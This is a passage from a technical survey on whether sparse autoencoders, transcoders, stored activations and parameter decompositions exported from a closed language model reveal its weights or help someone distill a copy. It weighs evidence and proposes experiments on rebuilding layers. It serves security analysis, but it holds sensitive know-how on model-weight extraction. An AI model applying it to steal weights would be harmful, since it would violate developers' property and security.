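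The file often includes the mean activation too. The SAEs that Borobia and colleagues trained take inputs of the form $(h-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate. Such an SAE works only if $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come with it. In other designs, the decoder bias gives a rougher estimate of the mean. The feature directions reveal little about it, since *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports median angles of 90 to 94 degrees between decoder directions and the mean.

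The holder also learns the directions in which the activations vary most, because an SAE that missed them would have a large reconstruction error. Some of these directions appear in the dictionary as pairs of nearly opposite features, which the holder can find by taking dot products. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that most features active on more than 30% of tokens come in such pairs. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) explains this with a one-dimensional example. A feature's activation can't be negative, so a quantity that is nearly always present and can be positive or negative needs two opposite features, whereas a quantity that is usually zero needs only one. Each pair therefore marks a line along which the model's activations vary on most text.

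If the developer also exports feature activations for a set of texts, the holder can multiply them by the decoder to approximately recover the original activation vectors. For security purposes, exporting the feature activations is therefore nearly equivalent to exporting the original vectors.

The dictionary leaves out how the model computes a feature and what later layers do with it. The encoder can detect a feature in an activation, but it doesn't show which attention heads and neurons put it there. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) replaced a model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text. This test required the original model to produce the activation and its remaining layers to turn the reconstruction into a prediction. In Llama-3-8B, errors introduced in early and middle layers grew more on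 the way to the output than errors introduced in late layers. How much a small change affects the output therefore depends on weights that the dictionary's holder doesn't have.

### How much comes from the text

Some of what looks like knowledge in a dictionary would be there even if the model had learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A Llama model explained 100 features from each SAE, based on passages that activated them. It then used each explanation to judge whether the tokens highlighted in other passages were the ones that activated the feature.

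In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, the researchers gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, and the scores fell to near chance. Features in the random models tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while features in the trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

A transformer with random weights still carries each token's identity forward, and an SAE can pick that up. A feature labelled with a single word may therefore reveal only that the word occurs in the corpus. But the numerical directions in a random model's dictionary still depend on its weights, so the experiment, which concerns only labels and their scores, can't show that directions contain no information about weights.

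In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the decoder directions by training SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma 2 2B and comparing them with baseline SAEs whose parts they had restricted to random values. In one baseline, the decoder directions stayed fixed at their random starting values. In another, each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The baselines explained 79% of the variance, against 85% for ordinary SAEs. They scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90, and 0.73 on a test of editing what the model recalls, against 0.72.

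With a minimum cosine of 0.8, at least 64% of each decoder direction's squared length lies along its random starting direction. A decoder can therefore work well even when most of its content came from a random number generator. Ordinary SAEs don't have this constraint, but Korznikov and colleagues introduced the baseline because they had noticed that ordinary decoder directions also stay near their starting points. When they do, much of the file's information about the model must be in the encoder and in the small corrections to the decoder.

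Another test used artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, some common and some rare, in a 100-dimensional space. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but found only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them common. The fourth found 43%. A dictionary that reconstructs activations well may therefore still miss most of the directions that generated them.

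### How much comes from the random seed

If a dictionary were a readout of the model, training it twice should produce the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting weights and found that well under half the features reappeared. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations and got a much higher figure, while Borobia and colleagues got a very low one.

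| Study | Model | Features per SAE | What counts as a match | Features matched across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | Paired features with encoder and decoder cosines of at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | The same | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7 with any feature | About 75% on average |
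| Borobia and colleagues | Three models of 1B to 2B | 8 times the hidden dimension | Each feature is the other's nearest, with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | 1.1% to 3.9% |

The matching rules account for some of the spread, and the amount of training data probably accounts for more. Borobia and colleagues used 1.5 million tokens, compared with 1 billion for Gerasimov's group and 8 billion for the Pythia SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training raises the overlap and that larger dictionaries lower it. Even when Gerasimov and colleagues extended training to 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the features still reappeared in almost no other run.

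The seed may matter more than a large change to the model. Borobia and colleagues compared an SAE for Gemma 3 1B with one for a copy after Wanda pruning removed 30% of its weights, and 67% of the features matched. When they compared two SAEs trained on the unchanged model with different seeds, about 3% matched. They conclude that features survive pruning, but they used seed 0 for both SAEs in the pruning comparison. If that gave the SAEs the same starting directions, the shared start could explain much of the agreement. Paulo and Belrose raise this objection to an earlier study that matched features between layers of Gemma 2, because DeepMind researchers had told them that every SAE in Gemma Scope began from the same seed. Repeating the pruning comparison with different seeds for the two SAEs would show how much of the agreement depends on the shared start.

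Gerasimov and colleagues found that although seed-dependent features rarely reappear individually, they occupy much the same subspace in every run, along different axes. These features are therefore not pure noise, and a developer can't rely on the randomness of training to hide which regions of activation space the model uses.

The features that do reappear reflect the trained model. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed. Stable features also accounted for most of the reconstruction and had more effect on the model's predictions than unstable ones. GPT-5 could tell the two apart with 88% accuracy from their written explanations alone, so someone with a single dictionary could make a fair guess at which features are stable.

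### Dark matter

Researchers use the term "dark matter" for the part of a model's activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that 75.5-million-parameter SAEs in the middle of Gemma 2 2B miss 21% to 24% of the variance, or 26% to 30% on content tokens. Both ranges reflect differences in how many features are active at once.

Larger dictionaries miss less, but the gains shrink. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs of different sizes on one layer of Gemma 2 9B. The unexplained fraction of the variance followed

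$$0.186 + 2.708\,F^{-0.317},$$

where $F$ is again the number of features. This gives about 31% for 16,384 features and 22% for a million. The parameter count goes from 117 million to 7.5 billion over that range, so the holder of the larger file has 64 times as many numbers and a summary that is only somewhat more complete. If the trend continues, no dictionary of this type will get below 18.6%.

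Engels and colleagues then fitted a linear map to predict the SAE's error from each activation, using about 150,000 activations, and tested it on others. The map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors, which suggests that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces. With the predicted error added back, about 12% of the original variance remained unexplained on the Gemma 2 9B layer, however large the dictionary. Someone with only the dictionary can't restore the missing variance this way, because fitting the map requires real activations. But this isn't an established safeguard, because nobody has shown that a thief would need the missing variance.

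### Do any directions match the weights?

A dictionary arguably must contain pieces of the weights. If only a few neurons fire strongly on any token, an MLP's output is close to a sparse sum of columns of $W_2$. An SAE is trained to approximate activations as sparse sums of fixed directions, so learning the columns of $W_2$ might be its easiest solution.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features match single neurons, but an SAE has less information to learn from, because it is trained only on the MLP's outputs. Even in ideal conditions, its match is rough. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on children's stories in which exactly 8 of 8,192 neurons fire in each MLP. They then trained an SAE on one MLP's outputs, with the same number of features and the same sparsity. On average, the closest decoder direction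 had a cosine of 0.465 with a neuron's true output weights. The closest of 8,192 random directions in this 256-dimensional space would have a cosine of about 0.24, so the SAE's directions do reflect the neurons' weights, but far too imprecisely to serve as a copy.

Dictionary features align somewhat better with the embedding matrix. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.674 between features that respond to one token and that token's embedding, against 0.392 for features with mixed meanings. The holder can also use a single-token feature's label to identify which row of the matrix it approximates. But at a cosine of 0.674, more than half of the feature direction's squared length is orthogonal to the embedding.

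*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) multiplied decoder directions by the unembedding matrix $W$, the model's final matrix, to find which tokens each feature favours. Around a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models favoured a coherent group of tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "cold". In Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from almost none in the first layers to over 50% in the last. Turning such a feature off changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, against at most 0.13 for comparison features. The dictionary and $W$ are clearly related, even though SAE training never involves $W$, presumably because the model learned to produce activations that $W$ can turn into useful token scores. However, a feature can favour coherent tokens without closely matching any row of $W$, and the test requires the model's own $W$.

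For SAEs on the residual stream, which include all of Qwen-Scope, none of these studies measures how closely the decoder directions match individual rows of $W$ or the output weights of individual neurons. An open model would be enough to find out. For each decoder direction $d_i$, one would compute the score that *VASAE* (2026) uses for token embeddings,

$$s_i = \max_v \cos(d_i, w_v),$$

with $w_v$ running over the rows of $W$ and then over the neurons' output weights in every earlier layer. Random directions with the same covariance as the activations would provide the baseline, because high-variance directions can resemble weights without copying any one of them.

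A second test would combine the dictionary with an attack on the logits, which leaves the rotation of $W$ unknown. If enough features have labels that identify their output tokens, an attacker could search for the rotation that best aligns the extracted rows of $W$ with those features' decoder directions. Each pair of vectors constrains the rotation only noisily, but a dictionary might provide thousands of pairs. If the recovered rotation were close to the true one, the dictionary would help the attacker express the model's last layer in the developer's own coordinates, even if it contained no exact weights.

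## Does a transcoder give away the layer it imitates?

A transcoder probably gives away more than an SAE, because researchers train it to reproduce what a layer computes. In the later layers of several open models, many transcoder features point in roughly the same directions as individual MLP neurons, and these features account for much of the transcoder's output. Nobody seems to have tried to rebuild a layer's weights from a transcoder, so the evidence for leakage is indirect and comes from interpretability research.

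### The training target

A transcoder that perfectly predicted an MLP layer's output for every possible input would compute the same function as the layer. A perfect SAE, by contrast, would return every activation unchanged, which is the same function for every model.

With $x$ for the vector that enters the MLP, $T(x)$ for the transcoder's output and $f_j(x)$ for the activation of feature $j$, training minimises the average of

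$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - T(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j(x).$$

The second term keeps most features at zero. Dunefsky (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained such networks on language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The model's own weights stay fixed while the transcoder trains on up to billions of tokens, according to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). That paper's transcoders for the Qwen3 models have 163,840 features per layer, while a layer of Qwen3-4B has only 9,728 neurons.

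A transcoder has nearly the same form as the layer it imitates. In the notation used above for gated MLPs, the layer computes $\sum_i c_i\,\sigma(a_i\cdot x)(b_i\cdot x)$. Both networks take dot products of $x$ with fixed reading directions, apply a nonlinear function, and use the results to weight a sum of fixed output directions. A transcoder's encoder contains its reading directions, and its decoder contains its output directions. It is therefore plausible that training a transcoder would recover some of the layer's directions.

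Someone who holds a transcoder can feed it any vector, but using that access to run the chosen-input attacks would recover only the transcoder's own parameters, which they already have. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) also points out that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a different function from the layer it imitates, and so could have large errors on unusual inputs.

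### Cross-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features write to later layers as well as their own, on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed Anthropic model. With $y^\ell$ for the true MLP output at layer $\ell$, $\hat y^\ell$ for the reconstruction and $a_i^\ell$ for the activation of feature $i$, they minimised

$$\sum_\ell \|\hat y^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell\sum_i \tanh\!\left(\kappa\,\|W^{\ell}_{dec,i}\|\,a^\ell_i\right),$$

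where $W^{\ell}_{dec,i}$ contains all the output vectors of feature $i$ laid end to end. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty roughly counts the active features.

These objects are huge. With $L$ layers, $F$ features per layer and hidden dimension $d$, the encoders have $LFd$ weights. Features at the first layer need $L$ decoders, features at the second need $L-1$, and so on, which makes $L(L+1)/2$ decoders with $Fd$ weights each. The total is

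$$N = LFd + \frac{L(L+1)}{2}Fd = \frac{L(L+3)}{2}\,Fd.$$

An open cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, a hidden dimension of 2,304 and 16,384 features per layer. $Fd$ is therefore about 37.7 million and the multiplier is 377, so $N$ is about 14.2 billion. That is over five times as many parameters as the whole model has and more than eight times as many as its 26 MLPs have. A set of 26 ordinary transcoders with the same number of features would have about 2 billion.

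*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) released a cross-layer transcoder for Qwen3-8B with 32,768 features at each of the 36 layers. By the same formula, it has about 94 billion parameters.

Despite its size, a cross-layer transcoder may be less useful to someone who wants a particular layer. Its reconstruction of layer 20's output adds up contributions from features at 20 different layers, so it isn't a function of layer 20's input alone, and no single layer's part can be cut out and used in place of the original layer. The transcoder may also divide the computation between layers differently from the model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) shows, in a toy model with a known mechanism, that a cross-layer transcoder can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts that give the same answer.

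### Neurons in the dictionary

Shabalin and Piotrowski studied what transcoders offer interpretability researchers that neurons don't. They examined 13 open transcoders, two of them cross-layer, for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. All these models have gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two projections of the input, so the researchers first had to decide what to count as each neuron's input direction.

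When a gated neuron is strongly active, its gate reading $a_i\cdot x$ is usually large and positive, while its value reading $b_i\cdot x$ can have either sign. In that range the function $\sigma$ changes its input very little, and the neuron's sensitivity to $x$ is approximately

$$(b_i\cdot x)\,a_i + (a_i\cdot x)\,b_i.$$

If the two readings are similar in size, this vector points along $b_i + a_i$ when the value reading is positive and along $b_i - a_i$ when it is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count every neuron twice. One version reads $b_i + a_i$ and writes $c_i$, and the other reads $b_i - a_i$ and writes $-c_i$. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder have cosines above a threshold, usually 0.7, with the read and write vectors, respectively, of the same version of the same neuron.

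In the second half of the models, neuron features made up 14% to 59% of all active features, and more than half in seven of the 13 transcoders. In the first half they made up 10% to 46%, and they were almost absent in the first few layers of Gemma 3 4B. With a looser threshold of 0.6, they made up 38% to 83% two-thirds of the way through each model. Neuron features are a much smaller share of the dictionary, because they fire far more often than other features. In the second half of Gemma 3 27B, they were 18% of the features in the dictionary but 55% of the active ones.

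The matches hold for activations as well as geometry. A neuron's activation predicts when its neuron feature fires with a median AUROC of at least 0.977 (0.5 is chance), although the feature typically fires only about a third as often as the neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski also studied addition in Llama 3.1 8B, which earlier work had traced to 28 neurons in one layer. In one transcoder, 87 features wrote to the same small subspace as those neurons, and 63 of them had a decoder cosine above 0.7 with one of the 28. Removing the contributions of all 87 cut the model's addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

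*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) earlier found that most transcoder features have no similar counterpart in the original layer. This is compatible with the result above, despite the apparent disagreement, because a transcoder can have many more features than the layer has neurons. A layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 counting both signs, and its published transcoder has about 262,000 features. Most of those features would lack a neuron of their own even if every neuron had a perfect match.

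The other features reveal much less about the layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the transcoder's Jacobian, the matrix describing how its output responds to small changes in the input, with the MLP's Jacobian. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine between the two was about 0.3. The neuron features account for nearly all of this agreement, since they gave about 0.3 on their own and the remaining features gave only about 0.05. Even the whole transcoder therefore poorly predicts how the layer responds to small changes in its input.

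### What a match would tell a thief

Shabalin and Piotrowski were not studying theft, so any conclusion about leakage from their measurements is an inference. For their most relevant result, they trained transcoders of different sizes on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and counted the neurons whose output direction $c_i$ matched a decoder column.

| Cosine of at least | Angle at most | Squared length shared, at least | Neurons matched, 32,000 features | 256,000 features | 1 million features |
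|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60° | 25% | 86% | 96% | 97% |
| 0.7 | 46° | 49% | 78% | 93% | 93% |
| 0.9 | 26° | 81% | 56% | 86% | 85% |

A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance in this 2,560-dimensional space, where the closest of 256,000 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.1. But the feature is still far from a copy of the neuron, because even with the best possible scaling the error is 71% of the neuron's length. At a cosine of 0.9, the error is still 44%. By comparison, Shi and Fu's chosen-input attack on gated MLPs had median errors below 5%, even in low-precision arithmetic.

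The thresholds are minimums, though, and the last row shows that more than half of the neurons had a match of at least 0.9 even in the smallest dictionary.

These figures cover only what neurons write. In the 256,000-feature transcoder, about 14,200 features matched a neuron in both what it reads and what it writes, at a threshold of 0.7. There are 20,480 signed neurons, so at most 69% of them can have such a match.

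A holder would then have to work out how to turn a feature back into a neuron. Cosines don't determine the lengths of the neuron's weight vectors. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling $b_i$ and halving $c_i$ leaves the neuron's output unchanged. But the length of the gate row $a_i$ does matter, because $\sigma$ is nonlinear, and the transcoder has no parameter that corresponds to that length.

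The gate also hides the individual rows. One neuron feature approximates the direction of $b_i + a_i$, which doesn't determine $a_i$ or $b_i$. If the dictionary contains features for both signs of the neuron, the holder can do better, since

$$\tfrac12\big[(b_i+a_i)+(b_i-a_i)\big] = b_i, \qquad \tfrac12\big[(b_i+a_i)-(b_i-a_i)\big] = a_i.$$

Such pairs seem to be common. In the published transcoder for layer 22, neurons with a match typically had two features, one for each sign. The holder could look for pairs without seeing the weights, because the two decoders in a pair should point in nearly opposite directions. Nobody has tested this approach, and the holder would still have to guess the relative lengths of the two encoder directions. Any errors in the features would also carry over to $a_i$ and $b_i$.

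All this applies best to the later layers of dense models. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained a transcoder on one layer of a Qwen mixture-of-experts model, which divides its neurons into groups and uses only a few groups for each token. Only 25.6% of that layer's 131,584 neurons had a matching feature. If a closed model has this design, a transcoder of ordinary size may reveal much less about it than the results for Gemma 3 4B suggest.

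### Several seeds, or a start from the weights

Neuron features are also hard to pick out. They make up 5% to 6% of the dictionary in the 256,000-feature transcoder, and nothing in the file marks them. Published firing rates would help identify them, because they fire so often. A second transcoder trained from a different random seed might help more.

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their seed and looked for features that recurred with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7. As with SAEs, most features did not recur. In the 32,000-feature dictionaries, about 9,800 did, and 78% of those were neuron features. In the 256,000-feature dictionaries, about 20,400 recurred, and 62% of those were neuron features. Someone with both transcoders in a pair could therefore discard the features that appear in only one and be left with mostly real neurons.

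This depends on how the developer trained the transcoders. The figures above come from a design that keeps a fixed number of features active for each token. With JumpReLU, a common alternative that gives each feature its own activation threshold, about 67,000 of 262,000 features recurred, and at most a fifth of those were neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski can't explain what the others represent. Someone with two JumpReLU transcoders would get a much longer and less useful list.

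Several seeds could also sharpen the directions themselves. Suppose $n$ transcoders each contain a feature whose cosine with the same neuron direction is $c$, and that their errors are unrelated. The average of the $n$ features, scaled to equal length, has a cosine of about

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{c^2 + (1-c^2)/n}}$$

with the true direction. For $c = 0.7$ this gives 0.81 with two seeds, 0.89 with four and 0.95 with ten. The real gain would probably be smaller. Neuron features fire on only some of the contexts that activate their neurons, and if different seeds settle on the same contexts, averaging won't remove the resulting error. Anyone could check this on an open model by averaging matched features and comparing them with the true weights.

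A developer can also put the weights into the transcoder by accident. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend considering a training method in which every encoder row starts as a copy of a neuron's reading direction, $b_i + a_i$ or $b_i - a_i$ with either overall sign, plus 10% random noise. Training then converges faster, wastes fewer features, and largely preserves the starting directions. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the share of features whose encoder had a cosine above 0.5 with a neuron rose from 11% to 92%. For decoders, which started at zero, the share rose from 12% to 93%. The method is sensible for research on an open model, but with a closed model, the exported encoder would have started as a slightly noisy copy of directions from the weights, and the developer would be relying on training to erase them.

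Another kind of artifact contains the weights by design. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix of a small language model into simple pieces,

$$W_\ell = \sum_k U_k V_k^\top + \Delta_\ell,$$

where each piece is the product of two vectors and $\Delta_\ell$ is whatever the pieces miss. The model had four layers and 67 million parameters. Researchers like such decompositions because, unlike transcoders, they describe the parameters that actually do the computing. For the same reason, anyone who receives all the pieces and the remainder can add them up and get the original matrix exactly. A developer should treat a complete export of this kind as an export of the weights, even if every piece comes with a friendly label.

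### How well replacement models work

Someone who has the transcoders may not care about individual neurons if the transcoders can replace the MLPs. Researchers build replacement models to study the original model, so they have measured how well this substitution works.

Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of their 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder of 10 million features. The replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They had selected prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens. The transcoder's average reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, their largest transcoder had 30 million features and an error of 21.7%.

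Smaller models show a similar drop in quality. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) replaced every MLP with a transcoder in a 410-million-parameter language model adapted to biological data. The model's prediction loss rose from 2.48 to 4.63, compared with 12.67 when the MLPs were removed. The transcoders therefore avoided about 79% of the increase in loss caused by removing the MLPs. But if the loss is measured in nats, as is usual, the replacement model gave the correct token, on average, about a ninth of the probability that the original did.

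The errors build up because each transcoder learned from the original model's activations and now has to work with the output of other transcoders. Leave attention aside, let $e_\ell$ be the error in the residual stream after layer $\ell$, let $J_\ell$ be the transcoder's Jacobian and let $r_\ell$ be the error it makes even on a correct input. For small errors,

$$e_\ell \approx (I + J_\ell)\,e_{\ell-1} + r_\ell.$$

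Each layer alters the error it receives, adds some of its own and passes on the result. Larger errors also move the next transcoder's inputs further from those it saw in training. Ameisen and colleagues tested something close to this by applying the same perturbations to the original model and a version of the replacement model. One layer later, the effects on the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the discrepancies grew substantially over further layers.

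Adding features to a transcoder reduces its error only slowly. Zhuo and colleagues found that their transcoders for Qwen3-8B left about 27% of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained on average. When every layer had the same number of active features, the unexplained share was over 40% in some middle layers. As they increased the number of features per layer, $F$, from about 8,000 to 33,000, the unexplained share fell in proportion to $F^{-0.16}$. If that trend continued, halving the unexplained share would take about 76 times as many features.

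Reconstruction error is an imperfect guide to behaviour, however. Shabalin and Piotrowski built a replacement from the original MLPs by keeping only the most active neurons for each token and adding a small trained correction. It reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately than transcoders did, but its text predictions were closer to the original model's. Some of what a transcoder adds beyond the neurons may therefore improve its reconstruction score without making a copy behave more like the original. Bushnaq and colleagues found a related problem when they replaced all four MLPs of their small model. Transcoders trained to preserve the model's final output tended to do well on the test that matched their training but not when the conditions changed.

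Researchers can cancel the remaining errors on a given prompt by running the original model, recording what each transcoder gets wrong and adding the difference back. The corrected replacement matches the original exactly on that prompt, but someone without the original model can't calculate the corrections. Anthropic used this method for the attribution graphs it published for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

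Someone with only the transcoders can't run the uncorrected version either. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, from the AI company Goodfire, explains that a replacement model combines the transcoders with the base model's original embeddings, attention layers, rescaling steps and output matrix. In Gemma 2 2B, the MLPs account for about 1.7 billion of the 2.6 billion parameters, so a full set of transcoders would leave about 0.9 billion with no substitute. The holder can calculate roughly what a layer would do to a vector $x$, but can't turn a sentence into the right $x$. An attack on the logits could supply the output matrix up to a rotation, but no published attack recovers the attention weights of a large model through an ordinary interface.

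### Rebuilding a layer from its transcoder

An experiment on an open model could measure the leak directly. One group would hide the MLP weights of a model such as Gemma 3 4B and give a second group only the transcoders. The second group would try to rebuild each MLP in its original form, with 10,240 gated neurons per layer. The first group would then combine the rebuilt MLPs with the model's original attention layers and embeddings and measure the prediction loss.

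The closest existing result comes from Shabalin and Piotrowski, who trained a new gated MLP to imitate layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B. This student had the original's architecture and number of neurons, was trained on about 330 million of the layer's real input and output vectors, and left only 2.3% of the variance unexplained. At a cosine threshold of 0.7 on both sides, 72.6% of the original's neurons had a match in the student, and at 0.9, 52.2% did. The share matched at 0.7 fell to 28.2% when the student had half as many neurons and to 0.9% when it had an eighth as many, though even the smallest student explained about 85% of the variance.

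That experiment is better evidence about a leak of stored activations than about a leak of transcoders, because the student was trained on the layer's true outputs. It shows that ordinary training on a layer's inputs and outputs can recover rough versions of many weights without cryptanalysis. It also shows that a small network can imitate a layer fairly well while containing almost none of the layer's neurons.

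Someone with only a transcoder would have to use $T(x)$ in place of the true outputs and would also need realistic inputs. The second group should therefore run the test once with real activations and once with random vectors that have a plausible mean and covariance. They could initialize the rebuilt neurons from the paired features described above and compare the results with random initialization. Repeating the test with several seeds, and with a transcoder initialized from neuron directions, would show how much those choices add to the leak.

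The loss should be compared with that of the original model, the model with its MLPs removed, and the model with the transcoders inserted directly. The last comparison matters most. A student trained on $T(x)$ might inherit the transcoder's mistakes. But the true layer is a gated MLP and the transcoder isn't, so a student with the same form as the true layer might fail to fit some of those mistakes and end up closer to the original than the transcoder was. In that case, the transcoder's published fidelity would understate how closely its holder could reproduce the layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder for one layer of Gemma 3 4B in about three hours on a single GPU, so a small research group could run this test.

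## Would the artifacts help someone train a copy?

Stored activations can help someone train a copy, but in most recent experiments they add little to what the model's output probabilities provide. Dictionaries, transcoders and labels on their own probably help even less, although nobody seems to have trained a model on them. Someone can also train a copy on text generated by the closed model, which requires no artifacts, and companies already do this on a large scale.

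### Three losses

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher. The cheapest version uses only text. The student reads tokens $t_1,\dots,t_n$ that the teacher wrote and learns to predict each one from those before it:

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\log p^S_i(t_{i+1}),$$

where $p^S_i(t)$ is the probability that the student gives to token $t$ after the first $i$ tokens.

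If the teacher's logits are available, the student can match its whole probability distribution $p^T_i$:

$$L_{\text{logits}} = \frac{\tau^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_t p^T_i(t)\,\log\frac{p^T_i(t)}{p^S_i(t)}.$$

The teacher and the student both divide their logits by the temperature $\tau$ before the softmax, and a higher temperature gives unlikely tokens more weight. The distillation loss also trains the student to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to other plausible tokens.

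The third loss compares the models' activations, $h^T_i$ and $h^S_i$, at chosen layers. Guigon, Dixon and Sander (2026), in *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training*, scale both vectors to the same length and penalise the difference, which up to a constant factor is

$$L_{\text{act}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\|\frac{h^T_i}{\|h^T_i\|}-\frac{R\,h^S_i}{\|R\,h^S_i\|}\right\|^2.$$

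The matrix $R$ maps the student's activations into the teacher's hidden dimension. The developer trains it along with the student and discards it afterwards. Most methods minimise a weighted sum of all three losses.

### Bits per token

The table shows how much raw data each kind of signal contains for a teacher with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096, at 16 bits per number.

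| Signal for one token | Bits |
|---|---|
| The sampled token | at most 17 |
| The 128 largest logits, with their token numbers | 4,224 |
| One activation | 65,536 |
| All the logits | 2,097,152 |

One activation has about 3,900 times as many bits as a sampled token, but a student can't learn that much more from it. Bit counts can be misleading. For example, anyone who has the output matrix can compute all 131,072 logits in the bottom row from the 4,096 numbers in the final state $g$, so about 97% of the logits' bits are redundant to them.

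Activations are redundant too. Each one is a fixed function of the text and the weights, so for someone who has the text, no number of activations can contain more information about the model than its weights do. The weights of a model with 8 billion parameters take up 128 billion bits, and one layer's activations reach that total after 2 million tokens. Distillation runs use from 100 million to hundreds of billions of tokens.

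A large part of each activation also reflects an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, rotated the activations at one layer of a small Qwen model. This raised the squared difference from the originals from zero to about 700,000, although a rotated model can behave exactly as before. A student trained to match activations number by number therefore partly learns to copy coordinates that don't affect what the teacher can do.

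Size is also a practical obstacle. Developers can store only the 128 largest logits, but Guigon and colleagues point out that activations can't be truncated this way, so they stored only one layer's. For 108 billion tokens and their teacher's hidden dimension of 2,560, that layer's activations take about 550 terabytes at 16 bits per number. A file of a few hundred megabytes can be enough to recover a weight matrix by least squares, so limits on file size protect against distillation much better than against parameter recovery.

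### What activations add

Romero and colleagues introduced intermediate-layer matching in 2015 with FitNets. They first trained a student image network to match a middle layer of its teacher, then to match the teacher's outputs. TinyBERT, by Jiao and colleagues in 2020, extended the method to BERT, a language model that analyses text rather than writing it. The student matched BERT's embeddings, attention patterns and layer outputs. Many later studies reported gains, and *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds that it hardly matters which layers the student matches.

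Guigon and colleagues suspect that some of these gains came from uneven comparisons, because earlier studies often gave activation matching more computation and more careful tuning than the logits-only baseline. They trained students from scratch and gave each method equal computation. In their more successful version, the student spent the first 1% to 5% of its training budget matching the teacher's middle layer and the rest on ordinary distillation from logits.

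Swift and Psounis (2026), in *KDFP*, started from a pretrained student, which is closer to what a thief would do, since good open models are free. Han also used a pretrained student. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) instead built students by copying some of the teacher's layers.

| Study | Teacher → student | Training data | Measure | Text only | With logits | With logits and activations |
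|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guigon and colleagues | 3.4B → 123M | Up to 108 billion tokens | Prediction loss (lower is better) | 3.063 | 3.005 | 3.000 |
| Guigon and colleagues | 3.4B → 735M | Up to 168 billion tokens | The same | 2.639 | 2.609 | 2.607 |
| Swift and Psounis | 2.8B → 1.4B | 100 million tokens | Average benchmark score (higher is better) | 0.4227 | 0.4232 | 0.4291 |
| Han | 1.5B → 0.5B | 2,000 training steps | Perplexity (lower is better) | not tested | 20.77 | 20.94 |
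| *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* | 36 layers → 18 copied layers | Half of the HellaSwag benchmark | Accuracy on the other half | 43.0% | 52.2% | 55.1% |

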